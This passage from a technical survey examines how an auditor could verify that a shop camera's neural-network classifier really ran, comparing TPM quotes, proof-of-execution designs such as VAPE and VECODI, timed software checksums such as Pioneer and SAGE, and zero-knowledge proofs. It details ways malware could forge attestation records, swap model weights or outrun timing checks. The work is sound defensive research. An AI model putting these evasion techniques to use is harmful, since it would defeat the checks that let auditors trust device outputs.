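- a hash of the response
- a hash of the model's weight manifest, which the vendor also publishes
- the device's identifier
- the quantization level, meaning the number of bits used for each weight
- the version of the inference software

The software passes this record to the TPM with a request for a quote, and the TPM signs it together with the PCR values. A hash chain links each certificate to the one before. Anyone who wants to verify a certificate follows five steps:

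1. Check that the TPM's certificate chain leads to its manufacturer's published root certificate.
2. Verify the signature on the quote.
3. Compare the PCR values with those of a known-good system.
4. Compare the manifest hash with the one the model's vendor published.
5. Hash the response and compare the result with the hash in the certificate.

Vinjam and Narukulla conclude that passing all five steps "establishes hardware-rooted provenance". They present a design, with no implementation or test of it.

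The weakness is that the caller supplies the record to the TPM, in a field that the TPM signs without checking what it means. The documentation of tpm2-tss, a software library for TPMs, describes this field as "Data supplied by the caller". Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote* labels the corresponding field of the signed quote "external information supplied by caller".

Suppose the camera starts with the right software, and malware enters through a network bug an hour later. The malware loads M′, which classifies a woman walking in as "nobody". The malware then writes a record with the manifest hash of M and the response "nobody", and requests a quote. The first two verification steps succeed because the TPM is genuine and signed the quote. The third succeeds because the PCRs still hold the measurements from startup. The fourth succeeds because the malware copied the published hash, and the fifth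 because the response really is "nobody".

Only the fourth step concerns the model, and it compares a published hash with one supplied by software. A TPM signature over the supplied hash therefore shows only that software on a device with these startup measurements submitted it, not that the response came from the model. If the measured software is trustworthy and still controls the device, the auditor can infer that the model ran, but this inference depends on the third step and on nothing having changed since startup.

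The auditor has to take the quantization field on trust, for example. Vinjam and Narukulla also propose that a device should switch to fewer bits per weight when it gets hot. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they give indicative scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, of 80.5% with 16 bits and 74.1% with 2 bits. An operator who wanted to save power could run the 2-bit version and report 16 bits, and no verification step would reveal it.

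The record goes in a field that usually carries the auditor's nonce, according to *tss2_quote(1)*, the manual for a TPM command, and none of the record's seven fields is a nonce. An auditor who sends an unpredictable query can use its hash instead, but this doesn't work for the shop camera, which gets its pictures from a sensor. The software could easily fix this by hashing the record and the nonce together and submitting that hash. It would have to hash the record anyway, because a nonce can be at most 32 bytes, according to Fedorkow and colleagues, and three SHA-256 hashes alone take 96.

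The certificates improve on an unsigned server log in two ways. A camera that started with altered software fails the third step, and an answer edited after it was stored fails the fifth.

### The unmeasured NPU

Even without malware in the operating system, the measured file may differ from the weights the NPU uses. The main processor hashes the file in storage. The driver, the program that controls the NPU, then prepares the weights and has them copied into the NPU's memory. A faulty or altered driver can load something else without changing the file's hash. Microsoft therefore counts NPU drivers, and the hardware that copies data directly between memories, among the components that must be trusted.

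*NPU attestation*, a short undated note on a security blog, lists what a remote verifier would need to know about a Copilot+ PC, a class of Windows computers with an NPU:

| What the verifier needs | Coverage today |
|---|---|
| The NPU's hardware and firmware version | Good |
| The driver and software that send it work | Good |
| The hash of the loaded weights | Partial: sometimes the file, rarely the copy in the NPU's memory |
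| The preprocessing code | Essentially none |
| All of these in one quote with a nonce | Essentially none |

As a remedy, the note proposes extending measured boot to the loading of the model. The NPU's own firmware would hash the weights as they stream into its internal memory and add the result to a PCR. The quote would then contain this hash along with those of the inference software and the preprocessing code. In the shop camera, if malware left the file M in storage but sent M′ to the NPU, the firmware would add H(M′), and the auditor would see a wrong value.

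This would fix the most obvious hole in measured boot, but whether it works depends on several details. The note includes no prototype and does not explain how the hash would get from the NPU to the TPM. If the hash passes through the driver, a compromised driver can replace H(M′) with H(M). To prevent this, the NPU would need its own connection to the TPM or a key to sign the hash. The reference value may also differ from the hash of the model file, because drivers often rearrange or compress weights for a particular chip. The vendor or auditor would then have to compute a separate reference value for each combination of chip and driver version.

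If a network is too large for the NPU's internal memory, its weights stream in again for every picture. Hashing them each time takes more work, and adding each hash to the PCR would change the PCR's value every time. The firmware could instead compare each new hash with the first one and report only a difference. For a small classifier that stays in the NPU's memory, hashing the weights once at loading takes little work, but it doesn't show what happens to them afterwards.

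### Changes after the measurement

The camera checks the model when loading it, then uses it for weeks. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. During that time, malware can overwrite the weights in working memory, or a hardware fault can flip a bit in them. Neither changes the model file or the PCR.

Flipping a single bit can change a weight drastically. A common 16-bit format stores the weight 0.5 as 0 01110 0000000000, where the middle group of bits sets the size of the number. Flipping the first bit of that group turns 0.5 into 32,768. Small models for cameras often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, and flipping the first bit of one of these can turn 3 into −125. Many bit flips do little harm, but a value that far off can outweigh every other term in the sum it belongs to. An attacker who can write to memory freely doesn't need to rely on bit flips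 and can load all of M′.

The published procedures do not cover attacks after startup. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checks of running memory. Wisehart states that attestation covers only startup and leaves detection of later attacks to intrusion-detection software. But that software runs on the same device, so malware that controls the operating system may be able to disable it.

Microsoft recommends treating access to sensitive data and keys as a lease that expires unless the device provides fresh evidence that it is still in an approved state. The auditor could apply the same rule to the camera and stop accepting its counts when the evidence is a day old. But a new quote with a new nonce still contains the old measurements unless something has measured the device again.

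The simplest way to force new measurements is to restart the camera every night. A restart erases malware that exists only in working memory, and the new measurements change the PCR if malware has altered a measured file. The auditor can confirm that the restart happened, because a quote also contains the TPM's count of its own resets. Nightly restarts limit each undetected intrusion to about a day, but an attacker who got in through a network bug can use the same bug again the next morning.

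The camera could also hash the weights in working memory just before each picture. This works well against a random bit flip. But malware that controls the operating system can keep M in one part of memory for the hash and run M′ from another, or swap the two after the check. Preventing this requires a proof of execution, with the hashing done where the malware can't interfere.

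## Can small hardware additions prove that a given program ran?

A proof of execution ties a program's measurement to a particular run. Ordinary attestation, including a measured startup, cannot do this. *ASAP* (2022) points out that such attestation can show that a microcontroller has the right program installed, but not that the program ran correctly.

### The protocol

*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) sets out the protocol for small sensors. For the shop camera, let F be a function that reads a picture from the sensor, runs the classifier and writes the class to a fixed place in memory.

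1. The auditor sends a nonce n and names F.
2. The camera runs F from its first instruction to its last, with no interference from other software or hardware.
3. A protected component computes a token from n, the code of F and the output, using a key that no other software can read. If the auditor supplied an input, such as a brightness setting, the token has to cover that too.
4. The auditor checks the token against n, the known-good code of F and the reported output.

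De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define security as a game. The attacker controls all the ordinary software on the device and receives n and F. The attacker wins if the auditor accepts a token even though F did not run to completion between the request and the reply, or accepts an output that that run of F did not produce. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning.

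It matters whether a design measures the program before or after running it. SMART, a design from 2012, measured the program and then jumped to its first instruction. According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, this guarantees only that the program starts. Malware could interrupt the program and never resume it, or change its output. Their design, VAPE, runs the program first and measures it afterwards, while a small circuit tracks whether anything has interfered.

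### VRASED: guarding the key

Malware that can read the key can forge the token. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) presents VRASED, which protects the key on the MSP430, a cheap microcontroller that can address about 64 KB of memory. VRASED keeps the key K and a short attestation program in read-only memory, where software can't change them. The program derives a one-time key from K and the nonce, then uses it to compute an HMAC, a keyed hash, over a chosen part of memory. Only someone who knows K can compute or check the result.

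A monitor next to the processor reads seven signals:

- the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction
- whether the processor is reading from memory
- whether it is writing to memory
- the memory address it is using
- whether direct memory access (DMA), which moves data without the processor, is active
- the address that DMA is using
- whether an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor switch to other code, is occurring

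If the processor reads the key K while the program counter is outside the attestation program, the monitor resets the device before the next instruction. It does the same if software jumps into the middle of the attestation program, or if an interrupt arrives or DMA is active while that program runs. The program also has 2.3 KB of working memory to itself, so other software can't find traces of K there.

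The work on VRASED showed why these rules are needed. It found a flaw in SMART, which assumed that disabling interrupts takes effect instantly. There is a short delay, during which malware could obtain the key.

### VAPE: a flag that software cannot set

VRASED shows what was in memory when the attestation program measured it. VAPE adds evidence that the measured code had just run. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues renamed the design in *APEX* (2020), and it is now better known by that name.

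Its main addition is a one-bit flag, EXEC, which software can read but not write. The hardware sets EXEC to 1 when the program counter reaches the first instruction of F, and back to 0 if anything interferes. Afterwards, VRASED's attestation program computes the token

t = HMAC(kₙ, F, y, metadata),

where kₙ is the one-time key for nonce n, and y is the output. The metadata contains n, the memory boundaries of F and y, and EXEC. The auditor computes the same value with the agreed F and EXEC = 1. If the flag was 0, the two values differ and the auditor rejects the output.

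| What malware on the camera tries | What sets EXEC to 0 |
|---|---|
| Run altered code, then restore F before the measurement | A write to F's memory |
| Skip the instructions that read the sensor | Entering F anywhere but at its first instruction |
| Stop F early | Leaving F anywhere but at its last instruction |
| Pause F and change the scores | An interrupt during F |
| Change the scores by DMA | DMA activity during F |
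| Change "somebody entering" to "nobody" afterwards | A write to the output by anything except F |
| Run F early and attach the result to a later nonce | A write to the metadata, which holds the nonce |

Once the flag is 0, only a new run from the first instruction can set it to 1 again.

A neural network's weights must be in the same protected memory region as the code. If F loaded them from ordinary memory, malware could put M′ there before the run and still obtain a valid token. F must also contain all the code it uses, because a call to a shared library outside its memory would clear the flag.

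### What the proofs cover, and what the circuit costs

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the monitor's rules in linear temporal logic, which describes how a system may behave over time. The rule about interrupts, for example, is

G { (PC ∈ F) ∧ irq → ¬EXEC }.

It means that at every moment (G), if the program counter PC is inside F and an interrupt occurs (irq), EXEC is 0. A program called a model checker checked every state that the monitor's circuit can reach and found none that breaks a rule. A computer-aided proof showed that the rules together guarantee that EXEC is 1 during the measurement only after a complete, undisturbed run. A written proof showed that anyone who could forge a token could also defeat VRASED, and therefore forge an HMAC.

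This is unusually strong assurance for a security product, but it covers only the monitor and the attestation code, not F. The proofs assume that the processor follows its specification and that the compiler correctly translates the HMAC code, which comes from a verified library.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues measured the circuit on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip often used for prototypes, and found that it was small. An FPGA's basic logic blocks are lookup tables, and its registers store bits.

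| | Plain MSP430 | With VRASED | With VRASED and VAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 1,904 | 1,964 | 2,206 |
| Registers | 691 | 721 | 735 |
| Reserved working memory | None | 2,332 bytes | 2,341 bytes |
| Rules checked | None | 10 | 20 |
| Time to check the rules on a desktop computer | None | 0.4 s | 183.6 s |

F runs at its normal speed because the monitor works in parallel with the processor. The added hardware is small, but computing the token is slow, taking about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz for 8 KB of code and output.

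APEX resets the device when it detects a violation of the protections it takes from VRASED, but the events in the table of attacks above only void the proof, and the device keeps running. Dave, Banerjee and Patel (2023) object in *RARES* that an abrupt reset could be dangerous in an aircraft or car. RARES, which extends APEX, records ten types of violation in a 16-bit register so that developers can choose a response, such as idling the processor. It uses 2.3% more registers than APEX. The prototype still resets the device after a forbidden interrupt.

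### Sharing the processor with other tasks

The ban on interrupts is a bigger practical problem. For example, a camera can't answer network messages while F runs. *ASAP* relaxed the rule in 2022 so that the proved program could handle its own interrupts, but not those of other programs.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) goes further with PEARTS, which works with an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for microcontrollers that switches rapidly between tasks. When another task takes over, a trusted component locks F's memory and records the time and the address where F must resume. If the other task tries to use F's memory or a sensor that F is using, the component logs the attempt, then allows it, because blocking it could stop something urgent.

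The auditor receives the output, a log of interference and a log of every pause, all authenticated with the device's key. They should normally reject the output if the interference log has any entries. Pauses take more thought because their effect depends on when they happen. If F stops for half a second after taking the picture, the class is still right, but if it stops just before, it may miss a visitor.

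In tests with eight small programs, PEARTS made the program whose execution it was proving 10.6% to 19.8% slower when one other task was running, and up to 26.8% slower with eight. Its trusted part has only 569 lines of code and runs on a chip that is already on sale, in the secure world of TrustZone-M, Arm's version of TrustZone for microcontrollers. PEARTS therefore still needs a secure enclave, even though the proved program runs outside it.

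### VECODI and its third environment

The same is true of VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues designed for neural networks. Their test board had 64 KB of secure working memory, too little for their image classifier of about 76 KB. They therefore created a third environment in ordinary memory, called Shangri-La, with privileges between those of the normal and secure worlds.

Before the first run, code in the secure world locks the memory that holds F and the model, and checks their hashes. When a request arrives, this code turns off interrupts, unlocks the memory and starts F, which reads the camera and runs the classifier. The code unlocks the memory because a bug in F could damage the secure world if F ran while its memory was marked secure. Unlocking is safe because the processor has a single core and interrupts are off, so no other program can run until F finishes. The secure world then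 erases F's working memory, locks the code and model again, and signs the result.

VECODI defeats each of the four forgeries on Kiri and colleagues' list of requirements:

| Forgery | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Software invents an output without running F | Only the secure world has the signing key, and it signs only after F returns |
| F ran on another device | The signature doesn't match this device's public key |
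| F used another model | The signed model identifier is wrong, and altered weights fail the hash check |
| F stopped early, or other code ran | An incomplete run gets no signature, and the signature of other code doesn't match F |

VECODI has 1,523 lines of trusted code, about 96% fewer than the 34,865 in a design that runs everything in the secure world. Most of the code it moves out belongs to the library that does the neural network's arithmetic. Moving it protects the device's keys from bugs in that library, but helps the auditor less, because the auditor still needs the library to work correctly to get the right count.

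VECODI adds 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07%. The comparison version had to run in ordinary memory because the model didn't fit in the secure world. The figure also excludes signing the output, on the grounds that any comparable design would have to do the same. Signing takes another 230 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 1.4 seconds. When Kiri and colleagues connected a real camera, the difference between the two versions was still under a millisecond.

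Without TrustZone, F would still run and give the same answers, but malware could defeat the proof in three ways. It could read the signing key and sign any output. It could change the weights after the hash check, because nothing would lock the memory. It could also roll back the counter that VECODI uses to recognise old requests, then replay one. VAPE needs no enclave because it has hardware substitutes for all three protections. Its monitor guards the key, and the proof becomes invalid if anything writes to F's memory or if the nonce changes after the run.

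### Does the picture come from the sensor?

A proof of execution can also show where the input came from, if F reads the sensor itself. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues demonstrate this with a fire sensor that reports temperature and humidity. On their microcontroller, the sensor's wires correspond to a fixed memory address, and F's code contains that address. To substitute a stored reading, malware would have to change F or its output, and either change would invalidate the proof. Adapting an existing open-source program took about 30 extra lines of code.

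For the shop camera, this stops malware from feeding the classifier a stored picture of an empty doorway. F itself should also set the exposure and crop before taking the picture. Otherwise malware could turn the exposure down, and F would correctly classify a black image as "nobody". For the same reason, Joia Neto and colleagues say a proof must also protect a sensor's settings.

The proof covers only what happens after the sensor's signal enters the processor, so it is still valid if the shopkeeper tapes a photograph over the lens or replaces the sensor with a circuit that plays back a recording.

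Even if malware is the only threat, it can still control when F runs, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues go too far when they describe their sensors as ones that "cannot lie". A nonce shows that the run took place between the auditor's request and the camera's reply, but malware can wait within that period until the doorway is empty. In VAPE, malware can also read the output and, if it is "somebody entering", run F again with the same nonce until the output is "nobody". Each run is complete and undisturbed, so the token for the last one is valid. If the auditor signs the requests, VECODI's counter prevents these repeats by allowing only one run per request, but malware can still wait for the doorway to empty.

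The better solution is for F to keep the counter itself, taking pictures for an hour and outputting only the total. Kiri and colleagues suggest something similar, in which one run processes several pictures and a single proof covers all the results. But with VAPE or VECODI, F would occupy the processor for the whole hour. PEARTS would let other tasks run during that time, but the auditor would have a longer log to check.

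### Bugs, size and accelerators

A valid proof shows that F ran, but F may still have bugs. For example, if a picture with an unusual pattern triggers a memory error in F's preprocessing code, an attacker could use the error to make F's instructions run in the wrong order. The monitor would not detect this as long as the processor stayed inside F and left through its last instruction. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave this problem to the verifier, who can test or formally verify F before approving it. That is realistic for a 30-line program that reads a thermometer, but much harder for a neural network library.

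Control-flow attestation detects hijacked programs by recording the path they took through their instructions. *OAT* (2020) also detects attacks that change only a program's data, and it slowed real embedded programs by 2.7%. *Tiny-CFA* builds a minimal version on top of proofs of execution. Designs that record the path in hardware can require far too many resources for chips as small as the MSP430. In the VAPE paper's comparison, the least demanding of these designs needed almost as many lookup tables as the entire MSP430, plus 150 KB of dedicated memory.

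Model size is a harder limit for VAPE. VECODI's 76 KB classifier is larger than the MSP430's entire address space. Even if it fitted, computing the token at VAPE's speed would take about 8.6 seconds, which is too slow to check every visitor's picture. A faster processor or a hashing circuit would shorten this, but the time would still grow with the size of the model.

VAPE's rules also exclude most uses of an NPU, because an NPU typically fetches weights and pictures by DMA, and any DMA activity during F voids the proof. Allowing DMA would require a monitor that also checks what the NPU reads and writes, and the monitor's new rules would have to be verified. Shangri-La suits NPUs better because it runs in the normal world, which usually controls the accelerator. But Kiri and colleagues ran their classifier on the main processor, so they have not shown that the protection extends to an NPU.

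### Who holds the key, and who has the hardware?

Unlike signed logs, proofs of execution can prevent even a dishonest vendor's own operating system from faking a run of F, provided that the auditor has inspected F and someone other than the vendor installed the key. But a vendor that keeps a copy of the key can compute valid tokens for runs that never happened. In VAPE, as in Schneier and Kelsey's shared-key log, an auditor who can check an HMAC can also forge one. VECODI avoids this by using signatures. Kiri and colleagues mention a faster version with shared keys, but note that verifiers who distrust each other could not use it.

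All of these designs assume there are no physical attacks, so the formal proofs and tests don't cover a shopkeeper who extracts the key from the chip or disturbs its supply voltage.

The largest obstacle is that existing cameras lack the hardware. VRASED and VAPE, which their developers tested on FPGAs, change the processor's circuitry. A software update cannot do that, so a manufacturer would have to build the monitor into a new chip. PEARTS and VECODI run on commercially available chips, but only those with TrustZone-M. For an installed camera with neither the monitor nor TrustZone-M, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues see only one way to attest the software, which is to measure how quickly the camera answers.

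## Can response time replace a hardware root of trust?

Malware on a camera without protected hardware can read any key the camera stores, so software-based attestation uses no secret. The verifier sends a nonce, which the device uses to choose an unpredictable order for reading its own memory. The device combines the words it reads into a checksum. The verifier computes the same checksum from the memory's expected contents, and accepts the device's answer only if it matches and arrives before a deadline.

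Without the deadline, malware could easily pass. Suppose it has overwritten the word at address 500 and saved the original at address 9000. Whenever the checksum reads address 500, the malware has to supply the word from 9000 instead. It can't predict when that will happen, so it has to compare every address with 500, and each comparison takes time.

Reading memory in random order can also miss some words. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) sets the number of reads using the standard result that, for N words, 2N ln N random reads leave at most a 1/N chance of missing any. For 64 KB of memory, or 16,384 four-byte words, that is about 318,000 reads.

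### How late is a forged answer?

Let T be the time an honest device needs, and T′ the fastest time in which an altered device can produce the right checksum. Messages to the device and back take between d_min and d_max. An auditor who wants to accept every honest answer has to set the deadline at T + d_max, while a forged answer can arrive as early as T′ + d_min. The auditor therefore catches every forgery only if

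T′ − T > d_max − d_min.

More steps widen the gap on the left. If malware loses o clock cycles per step on a processor that runs c cycles per second, n steps delay it by n·o/c seconds. To outweigh a head start of a seconds, the auditor needs

n > c·a/o.

Seshadri and colleagues tested this on a 2.8 GHz Intel processor over a local network. The fastest attack they found added only 0.6 cycles per step. The attacker could save at most 0.2516 milliseconds elsewhere, nearly all of it through faster message delivery, so the number of steps, n, had to exceed about 1.17 million for the added delay to outweigh that saving. They used 2.5 million steps, which took about 49 milliseconds and delayed the attacker by about 0.54 milliseconds. No forged answer met the deadline in two hours of tests at each of two locations, but at one location 5 of 60 honest answers arrived late.

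If the auditor runs the same test on the shop camera over the internet, where a round trip takes between 20 and 60 milliseconds, the deadline has to be 49 + 60 = 109 milliseconds to allow for the slowest round trip. When the round trip takes only 20 milliseconds, the forged answer arrives after 49.54 + 20 = 69.54 milliseconds, almost 40 milliseconds before the deadline.

The auditor could ask for more steps, but a longer run also helps malware that forwards the nonce to a faster computer, and no number of steps solves both problems here. Outweighing a 40-millisecond head start takes about 187 million steps, or 3.7 seconds. A computer that is 10% faster saves about 330 milliseconds on a run that long, far more than an extra trip across the internet takes. On the short run it saves 4.5 milliseconds, which is less than the trip takes.

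On a local network, the helper can answer in time even on the short run, because the extra trip takes only about a quarter of a millisecond. Seshadri and colleagues therefore require a direct cable, or network switches that let the device reach only the verifier.

### Starting the classifier after the check

SWATT (Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues, 2004) applied timed checksums to the whole memory of small embedded devices. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues note in *SAGE* (2022) that this takes too long on systems with large memories. Even if the checksum is clean, malware hidden elsewhere can load the modified network M′ after the check and before the network runs.

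Pioneer addresses both problems. It applies the timed check only to a small program, the verification function, which then checks and starts the larger program. For the shop camera, let F again be a program that contains the weights, reads the sensor, and runs the classifier.

1. The auditor sends a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The verification function turns off interrupts and computes a checksum of its own code.
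3. The auditor checks the answer and the time.
4. The verification function hashes F together with the nonce and sends the hash, which the auditor compares with the expected value.
5. The verification function jumps directly to F, with interrupts still off.
6. F takes a picture, classifies it and sends the result.

The direct jump in step 5 connects the check to the run. Malware could use an interrupt to take over before the jump, so the checksum includes a processor register that shows whether interrupts are off. Some interrupts cannot be turned off, but when one occurs, the processor saves its state to a part of memory called the stack. Pioneer keeps part of the checksum there, so the saved state overwrites it and makes the final checksum wrong.

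VAPE enforces similar rules with a circuit. Pioneer likewise needs F to contain all the code F uses, and it assumes that no DMA transfer overwrites F between the hash and the jump.

### Ways around the deadline

*Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* (Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann, 2011) calls software attestation "generally vulnerable to network and collusion attacks", which include having a faster computer answer for the device. Other attacks on software attestation don't need a second computer.

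An attacker who finds a faster way to compute the checksum can use the saved time for forgery. Pioneer makes this harder by alternating addition with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. The order of the steps then matters, since (1 XOR 2) + 3 is 6 but 1 XOR (2 + 3) is 4, so an attacker can't rearrange them or divide them among several processors. But Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that their code was the fastest possible. When they inserted instructions that do nothing, some added no time, so an attacker could do a little work at those points without causing a delay.

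Malware can also evade the checksum because processors look up the addresses of instructions and data separately. By making the two lookups disagree, it can run altered code while the checksum reads a clean copy at the same virtual address. Seshadri and colleagues describe a possible defence, but Pioneer did not include it.

Malware could also put the whole operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the malware controls. Seshadri and colleagues argue that this would slow the checksum noticeably. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post, says that their argument rests on unfounded assumptions and that VMware's existing software demonstrates the vulnerability.

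On small devices, malware can also hide in memory that the checksum doesn't cover. In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated two general attacks on commercially available sensors, and specific attacks on SWATT and a related family of designs. The first general attack moves the malware out of program memory before the check, then restores it using return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the device's own legitimate code. The second compresses the legitimate code to make room for the malware, then decompresses each part when the checksum reads it. Some of these findings are contested. Filling unused memory with random data makes compression harder. Checking data memory as well removes one hiding place, but its contents change constantly and the verifier has to know what they should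 be.

Even if the device has no malware, the auditor has to know its exact processor, clock speed and memory speed. A processor running 2% faster than expected finishes Pioneer's 49-millisecond run almost a millisecond early, enough to hide the 0.54-millisecond delay. A shopkeeper could install a faster chip, and a vendor could change suppliers without telling the auditor.

### SAGE: checking a GPU from an enclave

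SAGE applies Pioneer's approach to Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. Its verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the same computer's main processor, and messages between the enclave and the GPU take only about 500 nanoseconds. SAGE still needs an enclave, but it lets one that is too slow to run a network check an unprotected accelerator. Many phones have the same division between a secure world and an unprotected NPU.

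Ivanov and colleagues set out six requirements for the checksum:

| Requirement | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The code is as fast as possible | Use faster code and spend the saved time on forgery |
| The checksum keeps the whole GPU busy | Run other work alongside it |
| The running time is predictable | Hide a delay in normal variation |
| The result depends on the nonce | Compute it before altering the code |
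| The result depends on the order of operations | Rearrange them to save time |
| Memory reads are unpredictable | Redirect only the reads that would reveal a change |

SAGE needed 221,184 parallel threads to keep the GPU busy. Reading from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and SAGE fills that time with arithmetic so that an attacker can't use it. Nvidia doesn't publish the details needed to write such code, so Ivanov and colleagues worked out the instruction format themselves.

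The fastest version ran at 99% of the GPU's peak performance and took 494.1 milliseconds on average. Adding one no-op instruction to the loop raised the average to 497.7 milliseconds. The fastest altered run took 496.6 milliseconds, which was still 0.2 milliseconds over the detection threshold.

Sensitivity to a single instruction was measured on this version, which lacks SAGE's defence against malware that runs altered code while checksumming a clean copy. The defence is code that keeps rewriting itself as it runs, and with it the checksum used only 75% of peak performance. An attacker could use the idle quarter to run inserted instructions with less delay, as Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge. They did not report testing an attack on the self-rewriting version. A third version reached 100%, but the verifier then needed 2,337 seconds to calculate the expected answer on the computer with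 the enclave.

After a successful check, SAGE treats the checksum as a short-lived secret, because only an unaltered GPU should be able to compute it that quickly. The GPU and the enclave use it to establish a key, which then protects commands and data. The verification function hashes the user's program and calls it directly, as in Pioneer. The program runs at normal speed, but the check took 757 million clock cycles, about 3.5 times as many as multiplying two 6,400 by 6,400 matrices. SAGE has to repeat the check before the user can run another program.

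Two assumptions weaken the result. First, SAGE trusts the GPU driver, which runs outside the enclave, even though the attacker is assumed to control the operating system. Ivanov and colleagues suggest moving the driver into the enclave in future. Second, they argue that a more powerful GPU elsewhere could not help the attacker, because the extra network trip would exceed the detection threshold. This holds only if the trip adds more time than the faster GPU saves. A GPU just 10% faster would save about 45 milliseconds on this run, while a trip within a data centre usually takes less than one millisecond.

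### TrustCheckpoints: malware that runs out of room

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) claims an "unconditional" software root of trust, which needs no keys or security hardware and holds regardless of the attacker's computing power. The method fills the chip's small, fast memory with known content and checks it hundreds of times. Malware can stay in that memory only by moving some of the content to slower memory and fetching it back on every pass.

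The checksum is a polynomial. Let vᵢ be word i of the memory, sᵢ a mask computed from random numbers that the verifier sends, and x another random number. The device computes

H = Σ (vᵢ XOR sᵢ)·xⁱ mod p,

where p is a large prime. Gligor and Woo proved in 2019 that, in a mathematical model of a computer, no method can reliably compute this with less time and memory than the standard one. Doku and Dinda set out to test how well such guarantees hold on real hardware.

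The experiment used a RockPro64, a small single-board computer, and checked 192 KB of memory 500 times on one of its Arm Cortex-A53 cores. A separate microcontroller, connected by a serial link, measured the time. Each test ran 50 times.

| Run | Average delay | Delay per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (9.59 seconds) | None | None |
| Malware swaps one word per pass with main memory | About 4,000 µs | About 8 µs |
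| Malware swaps one word per pass with a faster region used for input and output | About 1,000 µs | About 2 µs |

The honest runs had a standard deviation of 185 microseconds, so even the shorter delay stood out. Two of the three statistical rules classified every run correctly, while the third wrongly flagged 9% of honest runs in one comparison. With only 50 runs of each kind, a rule that made no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%.

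The shorter delay is only about 0.01% of the running time. Malware could hide it by raising the clock speed by 0.02%, so the timing check requires a clock that software cannot change. Doku and Dinda assume a fixed clock, and they include an external frequency lock in the minimal hardware support they call essential in practice.

There is also a problem with the checksum itself. Doku and Dinda say that several processors can't share the work because each step depends on the previous one. But a polynomial is easy to split. With a, b, c and d standing for four masked words,

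ax³ + bx² + cx + d = (ax + b)·x² + (cx + d).

One core can compute the first bracket while another computes the second. In the published algorithm, neither the masks nor the reading order depends on earlier results, so the full calculation splits in the same way. The RockPro64 has six cores, two of them faster than the one in the test. The test software turns the others off, but malware that controls the system could leave them on. Doku and Dinda did not test this attack. To rule it out, something outside the malware's control would have to keep the other cores off.

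A single check of all 4 GB of main memory took about 28 minutes. One statistical test distinguished an attack from honest runs, but the other's result was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.097). It is faster to check the fast memory first, then use the code there to hash the saved contents of main memory and erase the rest. For routine checks, Doku and Dinda recommend concentrating on critical regions, such as the core of the operating system, and scanning the whole memory only periodically.

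Despite being called "unconditional", the method also requires that the microcontroller and its link are tamper-proof, that other components don't write to memory during the check, and that the owner has measured normal running times on a trusted device beforehand. TrustCheckpoints removes the secret key from the device but needs trusted hardware next to it.

### Where a timed check can help

The method is most plausible when a technician visits the shop. They can disconnect the camera from the network, attach a laptop by cable and compare the camera's timing with that of an identical camera they trust. If the camera has Wi-Fi, they also have to block the signal, because malware could ignore a command to turn the Wi-Fi off. *Remote Attestation: A Literature Review* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes a similar use in SBAP, which checks an Apple keyboard's firmware from a directly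 connected computer. The verifier could also be a phone in the same room, as in a system by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues (2023) in which a smartphone checks a smart speaker using sound.

Unlike VAPE and signed logs, a response-time check uses no key that a dishonest vendor could copy. But the technician still needs to inspect F and open the camera to confirm which chips are inside.

If the check succeeds and F then runs under the technician's control, the technician has good evidence that F processed that picture. Once F ends, the ordinary software takes over again and can change any result that F left in memory. It can also load M′ for the next picture. A key that F created would be no safer, because nothing would protect it after F stopped. The check also provides no evidence about last month's counts, since malware can remove itself when the challenge arrives, as Seshadri and colleagues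 acknowledge. The check is more useful for cleaning up after an attack, when the technician can reinstall the camera's software and use the timed check to look for surviving malware before reconnecting the camera.

Almost none of the necessary conditions hold for a phone on the internet. Network delays vary by far more than the time that forgery adds, and malware can use the same connection to reach a faster computer. The phone changes its clock speed as it heats up, and it has several kinds of processor core. An ordinary app cannot turn off interrupts, which Pioneer requires. A correct, on-time answer would therefore show only that some computer had the expected contents of the phone's memory.

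## Can a device produce a mathematical proof of its inference?

When malware on the shop camera ran M′ and signed the hash of M, the auditor could have exposed it by running M on the same picture, but the vendor had promised to keep that picture on the camera. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The camera can use one to prove what M outputs for a picture without showing the picture, and the auditor can check the proof without relying on a protected key in the camera or on a deadline.

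*Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from the companies Rarimo and Distributed Lab, describes software that produces such proofs for small neural networks on a phone.

### Turning a network into equations

The software first rewrites the network as a list of equations, called constraints. In Bionetta's format, every constraint has the form

(weighted sum) × (weighted sum) = (weighted sum),

where the sums run over the inputs, the intermediate results and the output. For example, y = x₁³ + x₂² becomes three constraints:

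x₁ · x₁ = t₁
t₁ · x₁ = t₂
x₂ · x₂ = y − t₂

If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the other values are t₁ = 4, t₂ = 8 and y = 17. A prover who claims y = 18 breaks the third constraint, because its two sides would be 9 and 10. Neither the addition nor multiplication by a fixed number needs its own constraint, because both fit inside a weighted sum.

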